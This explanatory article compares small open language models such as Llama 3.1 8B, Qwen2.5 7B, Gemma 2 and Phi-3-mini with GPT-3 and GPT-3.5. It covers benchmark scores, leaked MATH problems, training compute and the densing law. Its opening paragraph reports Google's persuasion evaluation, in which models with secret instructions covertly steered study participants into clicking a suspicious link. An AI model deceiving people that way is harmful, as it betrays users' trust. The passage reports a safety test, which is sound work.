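Google also published results from persuasion experiments with the 27-billion-parameter version. In one, participants talked to what they thought was an ordinary learning assistant, but it had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link. Gemma 2 27B succeeded with 34% of them, while three of Google's API-only Gemini models succeeded with between 18% and 43%. Google thought people were probably easier to persuade because they trusted the setting of a paid study. In another experiment, the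 models tried to talk people into giving part of a £20 bonus to charity, and none raised significantly more than asking for a donation without a conversation.

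## Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B against GPT-3.5

Meta and Alibaba trained their small models on much more text. Google thought this had become an inefficient way to improve small models, which is partly why it used distillation for Gemma 2. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens and released it on 18 April 2024, five days before Phi-3-mini. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family, which includes a 7-billion-parameter model.

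Both amounts were far more than the models' size seemed to warrant. The usual guide was DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which estimates how much text makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Meta (2024) put the figure for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, so Llama 3 8B trained on about 75 times as much. At the same ratio of text to parameters, Qwen2.5 7B trained on about 100 times the recommended amount. Meta reported that its model was still improving "log-linearly" at 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the text brought roughly the same gain. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a commentary on the release, said this completely contradicted any notion of a Chinchilla-optimal dataset.

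Meta released Llama 3.1 8B three months after Llama 3 8B, and the difference between the two matters a great deal for the comparison with GPT-3.5.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2024 | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| Training text | Over 15 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Licence | Llama 3 Community License | An updated version of it | Apache 2.0 |

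Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows commercial use with few conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 was more restrictive. It required anyone redistributing the model to include an attribution notice, and it prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that prohibition for Llama 3.1 and explicitly allowed distillation.

### Training after the 15 trillion tokens

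Meta tuned Llama 3 8B on example conversations and on people's preferences between replies. It found that on difficult questions the model sometimes produced the correct reasoning but could not select it over its wrong attempts. Training on preferences improved its selection.

For Llama 3.1, Meta also used its new, much stronger 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during this later stage of training, according to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

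The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes how Alibaba tuned the model in three steps. Alibaba first trained it on over a million example conversations. It then collected about 150,000 pairs of replies to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software could often check the result, and trained the model to favour the reply that passed. In the last step, the model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a separate model scored them, and training favoured the replies that scored well compared with the others.

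The tuned Qwen2.5 7B solves 84.8% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 57.9% for the base model. Training on a huge amount of text therefore only partly explains how these models reached GPT-3.5's level.

### Llama 3 8B loses in Microsoft's tests

Microsoft included the tuned Llama 3 8B in the comparison it published with Phi-3-mini. Llama 3 8B averaged 67.3 over the twenty tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-3.5, and scored higher on only two, Social IQA (73.9% to 68.3%) and BoolQ (80.9% to 79.1%).

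Nearly half of the gap came from three tests. GPT-3.5 led by 18.1 points on TriviaQA's quiz questions, 17.1 on MATH's competition mathematics problems, and 16.8 on BIG-Bench Hard's puzzles. Without these tests, Llama would still have trailed by about 3.4 points on average.

Meta's launch post gives little reason to dispute this. Meta had people compare its models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 and two other systems on 1,800 prompts, covering uses such as brainstorming, coding and summarising. It kept the prompts from its own modelling teams so that they could not tune the models to them. But Meta highlighted the success of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is not a small model.

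### Llama 3.1 8B wins in Meta's

In July, Meta published a table that reversed the result. It is easy to misread, because the column is headed "Llama 3 8B" although *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that all its results are for Llama 3.1. These are the 13 scores the table gives for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Test | Task | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | Academic and professional questions | 69.4 | 70.7 |
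| MMLU, written reasoning | The same, with reasoning before the answer | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| IFEval | Follow exact instructions | 80.4 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval | Write Python functions | 72.6 | 68.0 |
| MBPP EvalPlus | Write short programs, with stricter checks | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.9 | 43.1 |
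| ARC Challenge | School science | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| BFCL | Call other software correctly | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Nexus | Call other software correctly | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| MGSM | School word problems in several languages | 68.9 | 51.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B leads on eight of the 13 benchmarks and averages 65.6, against 63.3 for GPT-3.5. Without MGSM, its average lead falls from 2.3 points to one.

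In the two MMLU rows, a change in prompting reverses a narrow lead. With five worked examples, GPT-3.5 leads Llama by 1.3 points. When the models see no examples but write out their reasoning before answering, Llama gains 3.6 points, GPT-3.5 loses 0.9, and Llama leads by 3.2. The questions and the tester are the same in both rows, so a writer could truthfully report either model as the winner.

### Separating the newer model from the test conditions

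Microsoft's and Meta's averages cover different Llama models, different tests and different ways of running them. Other figures from Microsoft help to separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the tests were run. A later part of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, including four tests on which Microsoft used the same number of worked examples as Meta. The next table shows each Llama model's lead over GPT-3.5 in percentage points, with both scores taken from the same company. A minus sign means that GPT-3.5 was ahead.

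| Test | Llama 3 8B, tested by Microsoft | Llama 3.1 8B, tested by Microsoft | Llama 3.1 8B, tested by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −4.9 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K | −0.7 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| MATH | −17.1 | +2.3 | +8.8 |
| HumanEval | −1.8 | +4.3 | +4.6 |
| Average | −6.1 | +1.9 | +3.8 |

The average moves 9.9 points in Llama's favour from the first column to the last. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 accounts for 8.0 of those points, and switching from Microsoft's figures to Meta's accounts for 1.9. MATH has a large effect on this, because the score Microsoft reported for Llama rose from 28.2% to 47.6% between the two versions. Without MATH, the total change is smaller, but the newer model still accounts for nearly all of it.

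Microsoft and Meta mostly agreed on these tests. Their results seemed to conflict because two different models had almost the same name.

Testing procedures differed, but the differences often affected both models equally. On HumanEval, Meta's scores for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 were about six points higher than Microsoft's, so Llama's lead hardly changed. Comparing Microsoft's score for Llama (66.5%) with Meta's score for GPT-3.5 (68.0%) would wrongly put GPT-3.5 ahead.

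A larger set of tests gives a slightly less favourable result. Microsoft used the same number of worked examples for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 13 tests. Averaged over these, with the corrected TruthfulQA score for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 trails GPT-3.5 by 4.8 points and Llama 3.1 trails it by 1.0. The 13 tests exclude TriviaQA, which would probably have widened the gap. Meta's table has no trivia test either, but it includes instruction following and mathematics in other languages, where Llama 3.1 does well. Whether Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-3.5 comes out slightly ahead therefore seems to depend on the choice of tests.

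Microsoft did not retest GPT-3.5 in the later round, so the middle column combines scores from two occasions, and the testing procedure may have changed in between. Meta's table also doesn't specify the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither problem is likely to explain a change as large as the one on MATH.

Most of Llama 3.1 8B's improvement over Llama 3 8B probably came from tuning. Meta reported that both base models scored 66.7% on MMLU, while MMLU-Pro rose only from 36.2% to 37.1% and AGIEval from 47.1% to 47.8%. Training on 15 trillion tokens had already brought Llama 3 8B fairly close to GPT-3.5, and better tuning, with help from a model fifty times larger, seems to have made Llama 3.1 8B roughly equal to it.

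### Qwen2.5 7B has much larger leads

Alibaba did not include GPT-3.5 in its comparisons, so comparing it with Qwen2.5 7B requires combining sources. Meta's table is the most suitable source for GPT-3.5's scores. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the same scores for Llama 3.1 8B as Meta does on MATH, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, down to the decimal. Alibaba evidently copied them, and so regarded its own results as comparable with Meta's.

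| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5, tested by Meta | GPT-3.5, tested by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2 | 69.4 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 | – |
| GPQA | 36.4 | 32.8 | 30.8 | – |
| GSM8K | 91.6 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 75.5 | 51.9 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 62.2 |

Qwen's MMLU score is for its base model with five worked examples, and all the other scores are for tuned models. (Microsoft's GPQA score for GPT-3.5 is missing from the table because it used worked examples.)

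Qwen2.5 7B leads on every row with either company's score for GPT-3.5. Microsoft's and Meta's scores for GPT-3.5 differ by 0.7 to 5.8 points on the four tests they share, which gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary with the tester. Qwen's leads of at least 30 points on MATH and 17 on HumanEval are far larger than these differences, but its lead of about three points on MMLU is within their range.

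Results on other tests were closer. On MBPP, Qwen scored 79.2%, between the 77.8% that Microsoft reported for GPT-3.5 and the 82.0% that Meta reported, though the three scores came from different versions of the test or used different numbers of examples. On IFEval, Qwen scored 1.3 points higher than Meta's figure for GPT-3.5.

At face value, this is a clearer win on exam-style tests than Phi-3-mini, Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 had. Gemma 2 9B still has the best-documented win in people's votes.

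### Completing MATH problems from partial text

Qwen's most impressive lead is on MATH, but there is direct evidence that Qwen2.5 models were trained on problems from that test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave base models only the beginning of each problem to complete. A model that wasn't trained on a problem can rarely complete it word for word.

In one case, the researchers asked for how many positive integers *n* > 1 a condition holds, but left out the condition. Qwen2.5-7B supplied it word for word, that 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

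The next table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it. MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. LiveMathBench is a collection whose May 2025 version came out after all three models.

| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
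| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models never guessed the ending of a problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, the newer sets that serve as a control. If they were simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end, they should sometimes have succeeded on these too. The drop to zero is strong evidence that the older problems were in Alibaba's training data.

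The 54.6% that Wu and colleagues emphasised is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separate Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. The general Qwen2.5 7B, compared with GPT-3.5 above, completed 21.2% (106 of the 500), still more than five times as many as Llama.

Llama may also have been trained on some MATH-500 problems. Given the first 80% of each problem, it completed 17.8% of MATH-500 but only 5% of the newer LiveMathBench, though the MATH-500 endings may just be easier to guess.

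Alibaba had tried to keep test questions out of its training data by deleting texts that shared long runs of tokens with them. This filter should have removed exact copies of MATH problems, but some evidently got through. Wu and colleagues suspected that the copies came from web pages, such as GitHub repositories, that present benchmark problems with their solutions. Alibaba does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study.

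### The experiment with random rewards

Developers often improve a model's mathematics by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Wu and colleagues had set out to explain other researchers' reports that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gained little or nothing. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have been bringing out something the Qwen2.5 models already had.

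It could have been memorised answers or general mathematical skill. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, each a random expression with up to 20 steps. The answers often had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for close ones. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

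where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 6,490.42 and the model gives 6,490.92, the first penalty is 0.25 and the second is negligible, so the reward is about 0.75.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these problems when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards made its training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The researchers concluded that the earlier gains on MATH-500 had come mainly from recalling leaked problems.

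They also proposed a mechanism. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, in their example to 20% above or below its old value. If the model already gives a token 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so the limit only corrects downward moves. Random rewards then tend to make likely tokens likelier, and in a memorised answer nearly every token is likely. A token at 50% can reach both its limits, 40% and 60%, so its probability isn't pushed upward in this way.

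The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is not a perfect control. Besides being new, long random sums differ from competition problems in requiring careful calculation and hardly any insight, which might be why random rewards failed on them. Shao and colleagues, who first reported the effect, instead thought that training brought out Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, attributing the effect to "memorization shortcuts". The test with partial problems is better evidence of contamination than the reward experiment because it doesn't depend on which explanation of the reward effect is right.

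### How much of Qwen's lead survives

Memorisation would undo Qwen's win on MATH only if it accounted for more than 30 points, and a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't. If the tuned Qwen2.5 7B remembers the same 21.2% of problems that the base model could complete, and solved all of them from memory, then it earned 75.5 − 21.2 = 54.3 points on the remaining 78.8% of the test, an accuracy of 69%. Removing instead the 40.2% of problems that the model could complete from the first 80% of the text gives an accuracy of 59%. Both figures are well above GPT-3.5's 43% to 45%.

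A model can memorize how to solve a problem without being able to reproduce its text, so the true effect could be larger. But even without memorization, it could probably have solved some of the problems it reproduced, and GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on MATH problems.

Wu and colleagues themselves thought Qwen2.5 was better at mathematics than Llama 3.1, citing Qwen's stronger results on new problems such as AIME 2025. Llama 3.1 had already roughly matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on MATH. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards surpassed the best of its 16 attempts from before training, but Llama 3.1 8B did not surpass its own. So Qwen2.5 7B very likely beats GPT-3.5 at mathematics, though by less than 30 points.

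Training on similar problems may explain part of the remaining lead. Alibaba's tuning data included mathematics problems from public datasets. Meta found that adding the training questions of GSM8K and MATH to the last stage of Llama 3 8B's main training raised the model's scores on held-out questions by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively. The same change made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta kept the training questions of common benchmarks out of that stage for its released models, saying this let it assess how well the models handled unfamiliar tasks.

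The lead in programming also looks sound. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so its problems may have leaked into training data, but Alibaba also tested on LiveCodeBench, which collects newer problems. Qwen2.5 7B solved 28.7% of those from May 2023 to September 2024, compared with 8.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. If it had mostly memorized HumanEval solutions, it should have lost its advantage on the newer problems. The comparison did not include GPT-3.5, so this evidence is indirect.

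The lead on MMLU is too small to rely on. *MMLU-CF* (2024) describes a similar test whose final questions its developers keep private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, but a small leak of MMLU questions into training data would be enough to produce a three-point lead.

There is no sign that Qwen2.5 7B caught up with GPT-3.5 in stored knowledge, where Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 8B were weakest. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives no TriviaQA score. In Alibaba's private English tests, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 52.7 in knowledge, compared with 68.1 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it scored higher than GPT-4o in mathematics, 56.9 to 52.4.

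## Why smaller models caught up and how long it took

The computing needed to train a language model depends on both its number of parameters and the amount of training text. GPT-3 had 23 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 7B, but Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 7B on 60 times as much text, so the smaller model took more computing to train.

### How much computing each model took

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is roughly

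$$C \approx 6ND$$

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 770 | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.3 |
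| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 2,400 | 8.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.6 |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each took more than twice as much computing to train as GPT-3, while Phi-3-mini took about a quarter as much and Gemma 2 2B about a tenth.

The formula is approximate, but it agrees with other evidence. For Gemma 2 9B it gives 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and Epoch AI lists 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. For the June 2024 update of Phi-3-mini, which was trained on 4.9 trillion tokens, it gives 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Microsoft trained that version for ten days on 512 H100 chips, which could have performed about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at full speed. If the formula is right, the chips ran at about a quarter of their maximum speed, which is plausible for a training run.

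Gemma 2 2B's figure excludes the computation used by its larger teacher model. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes the teacher as Gemma 2 27B. If so, running it once over the student's 2 trillion training tokens took about 2 × 27 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than three times as many as training the student. Even with these operations included, the total is less than half of GPT-3's, but it excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Phi-3-mini's figure similarly excludes the larger models that generated some of its training text.

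OpenAI has never disclosed the training compute of GPT-3.5. Epoch AI estimates that code-davinci-002, the base model of the series, took 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, but marks this figure as speculative. That would be about three times as much as Qwen2.5 7B and 35 times as much as Phi-3-mini. So the small models probably took less compute to train than GPT-3.5, though two of them took more than GPT-3.

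### Training past the compute-optimal point

DeepMind found that a model's parameters and training text should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. A model needs enough parameters to absorb the patterns in its training text, and enough text to learn to use all its parameters. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had taken about the same amount of computing to train.

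GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's rule implies that OpenAI would have got a better model from the same amount of computing by training about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was therefore more than three times too large for the computing used to train it, and some of the later reduction in model size only corrected this. LLaMA-13B, which roughly matched GPT-3 in 2023, was trained on 77 tokens per parameter with about a quarter of the computing used for GPT-3.

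The rule minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. If people process *T* tokens with the finished model, the computing over its lifetime is about

$$6ND + 2NT$$

Both terms grow with *N*, but only the first grows with *D*. If a model will be used heavily, developers can therefore save computing overall by overtraining a small model, or training it on more text than the rule recommends, as Meta did with LLaMA. Meta could have used the computing that went into Llama 3 8B to train a model of about 70 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, but processing each token would have taken nearly nine times as much computing.

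By the same formula, training Llama 3 8B took about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> more operations than training GPT-3, but each token it processes takes 16 billion operations instead of 350 billion. Its total compute, including training, falls below GPT-3's once each model has processed about 1.2 trillion tokens, which a million people would reach in a year if each processed 3,300 tokens a day. With open weights, most of this saving goes to the people who run the model, not to the company that trained it. The company still has a reason to pay for the extra training if it uses the model itself or wants other people to adopt it.

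Overtraining has become standard. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in open models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, and that recent models have about 20 times the ratio DeepMind recommended. Small models have the highest ratios. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, was trained on only 26 tokens per parameter according to Epoch AI, compared with about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

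### What a smaller model saves in use

A device has to hold a model's parameters in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a model rounded to about 4 bits, which gives 4.3 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and 95 gigabytes for GPT-3. The device also needs space for the KV cache, the model's record of the text so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for this at 8,000 tokens and another 2 for other software. An RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, can therefore hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, but GPT-3 would not fit on three of these cards.

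Size also limits speed, because the device generally has to read all the parameters for each token. When the 1.8-gigabyte Phi-3-mini generates 12 tokens a second on an iPhone, the phone reads at least 22 gigabytes a second. At that rate, GPT-3 would take about four seconds per token, even if a phone could store it.

Smaller models are one of several reasons why using AI has become cheaper. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the lowest price for a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. That is about 29-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a much slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year, for a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Starting from $20 makes the drop look larger, since OpenAI was charging a tenth as much for GPT-3.5 by mid-2023. The $0.075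 model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was available only through an API, so its price is poor evidence of its size. *The Price of Progress* attributes the general fall to market forces and better hardware as well as more efficient models.

### Better data, teachers and tuning

More text can't be the whole explanation. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, slightly more than Phi-3-mini took. Yet Llama 2 7B scored 45.3% on MMLU, while Phi-3-mini, released nine months later, scored 68.8%. Phi-3-mini's score is for a tuned model, but tuning had raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by only about two points, so tuning probably explains little of the gap. Microsoft's selection of educational web pages and its synthetic text probably explain most of it. However, MMLU favors models trained on this kind of data, and the advantage would be smaller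 on a test of trivia.

Distillation also helped, though the evidence on how much is mixed. In Google's experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points higher when trained with a teacher than without one. Xiao and colleagues compared five small models with the larger models they were made from, either by distillation or by cutting parts out. Only Gemma 2 9B made better use of its parameters than its original. These results are compatible because a teacher can improve a small model a good deal and still leave it weaker for its size than the teacher. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough.

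The comparisons with GPT-3 were between base models, so tuning played no part in them. Tuning did matter a great deal in matching GPT-3.5, as the gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B showed.

Small models were often trained on the output of larger ones, some of which were available only through an API. Microsoft trained the first Phi model partly on textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna-13B was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Google, Meta and Alibaba mainly used larger models of their own. Small models might therefore have caught up more slowly if nobody had built the large ones or sold access to them.

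Epoch AI estimates that, with better data and methods, developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 42-fold over the 25 months between code-davinci-002 and Phi-3-mini. This is close to the 35-fold difference between Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.5 and the figure for Phi-3-mini. The match is partly luck, since the GPT-3.5 figure is speculative and the Phi figure leaves out the compute used for its teacher models. At the same rate, compute would have fallen more than 100-fold between GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B, but it fell only about fourfold.

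### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given performance is falling. They defined a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

where *N* is its actual number of parameters and $\hat{N}$ is its effective number, the size at which a standard reference model would perform equally well. If a 9-billion-parameter model performs as well as a reference model with 27 billion, its density is 3.

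To estimate the effective size, the researchers trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula for how well a model of any size would predict correct answers to test questions. Models this small score close to chance on the tests themselves, so the researchers used larger existing models to work out how prediction quality translates into test scores. They could then convert a test score into a number of parameters.

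They applied this to 29 open base models released since February 2023, using five tests: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. The original LLaMA had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, a small model linked to the researchers' own group, reached about 3. The highest density available at time *t*, in days, fitted the line

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

with *A* ≈ 0.0073. It therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days, although the paper's summary rounds *A* to 0.007 and gives 3.3 months. The researchers called this the densing law. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

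MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out four months after Mistral 7B and performed about as well with 35% of the parameters.

Some of the increase in density comes from overtraining. The calculation assumes the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, however many the tested model used. Llama 3 8B gets a higher density score for matching a larger reference model, even though it trained on 15 times as much text. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training data. The law therefore describes well how much people can run on a given device, but it exaggerates how much more efficient training has become.

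The researchers acknowledge that the rate depends on the tests and the reference model. Comparing GPT-3 with the Qwen2.5 family, released 51 months later, shows how much the choice of test can matter. Over that period, the size needed to pass GPT-3 on MMLU fell from 175 billion parameters to at most half a billion, halving about every six months. On WinoGrande, where Qwen2.5 needed 3 billion parameters, the size halved about every nine months, and on HellaSwag, where it needed 7 billion, about every 11. These figures are rough because each family comes in only a few sizes, but all three halving times are much longer than 3.5 months.

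Another possible reason for the difference is that progress was slower at first. Using MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues estimate that density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT and every 95 days after it. They also warn that leaked test questions can inflate density. This concern is serious because the Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH problems from memory.

### Why facts take up space

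The densing law doesn't seem to apply to factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters because reasoning consists of general procedures, but that each arbitrary fact needs its own space. Li's example is the founding year of an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, which a model can't deduce from other facts.

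Choosing one year out of about 500 takes roughly 9 bits of information. Earlier studies that Li cites estimate that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, Phi-3-mini could hold at most about 0.95 gigabytes of facts and GPT-3 about 44. Neither model would reach its limit in practice, because both also need parameters for grammar and reasoning.

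Li tested this with 1,400 questions ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones of the same size. After allowing for size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, whereas Li calculated that the densing law would predict 1.29.

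The way Li selected the questions may have strengthened this result. Li ranked a set of existing models by capability and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. If the stronger models were also generally larger, this would have removed some questions on which a smaller model beat a larger one.

Training data also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Mistral 7B answered far more trivia questions correctly than Phi-3-small, which is about the same size, and LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on factual questions when neither was given worked examples. GPT-3 was trained on very little text for its size, so it could probably have stored much more knowledge than it did. Small models could therefore overtake it on common facts, but matching a large model trained on plenty of text will be much harder.

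### From each withheld system to its first open equal

How long open models took to catch up depends on what counts as equal and what counts as open. The table uses the strongest case for each system.

| OpenAI system | First open equal of any size | Delay | First small open equal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | The same model | 6 months |
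| GPT-3, June 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Llama 2 7B, July 2023 | 37 months |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 12 months | Gemma 2 9B, June 2024 | 19 months |

GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, so any copy of the same size was automatically small.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on tests without worked examples, but Meta gave its weights only to approved researchers. The public first got a model at GPT-3's level about 33 months after GPT-3's release, when someone leaked LLaMA. Llama 2 7B beat GPT-3 only narrowly on MMLU, but Mistral 7B beat GPT-3 convincingly two months later.

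The table dates GPT-3.5 from ChatGPT's launch, although OpenAI had released the first models in the series about eight months earlier. Mistral said that Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. Among small models, Phi-3-mini came close on tests by April 2024. Gemma 2 9B was the first to clearly beat GPT-3.5 in people's votes, but it was still worse at programming. If only mathematics and programming counted, the first small model to catch up would be Qwen2.5 7B, in September 2024. None of these small models matched GPT-3.5 in factual knowledge.

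Small models took 14 months longer than large ones to match GPT-3 and about seven months longer to match GPT-3.5. Open models were catching up faster, although OpenAI was also updating GPT-3.5, and the version Microsoft compared with Phi-3-mini was only five months old.

### Small models in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card lagged behind the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average distance between the lines.

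| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena, adjusted for style | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months and warned that it may be longer in everyday use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The longest lag in the table is for people's votes, which fits this explanation. The estimate covers models of up to 28 billion parameters, and later 40 billion, so most of them are several times larger than Llama 3 8B.

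Models under 10 billion parameters had improved quickly too. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model, made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 30% and 41% for Llama 3 8B a year earlier. It matched the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and narrowly beat o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model about eight months old, on GPQA Diamond.

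Other results varied much more between benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, while Anthropic's October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60%. But Hunyuan-4B scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Claude's 77%.

Reasoning models like DeepSeek's improve their answers by first writing out long chains of reasoning, which offsets some of the computation saved by their smaller size. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per reply. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations for that, nearly twice as many as GPT-3 needed for a direct 500-token answer. The longer text also expands the KV cache to about 16 gigabytes, which would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

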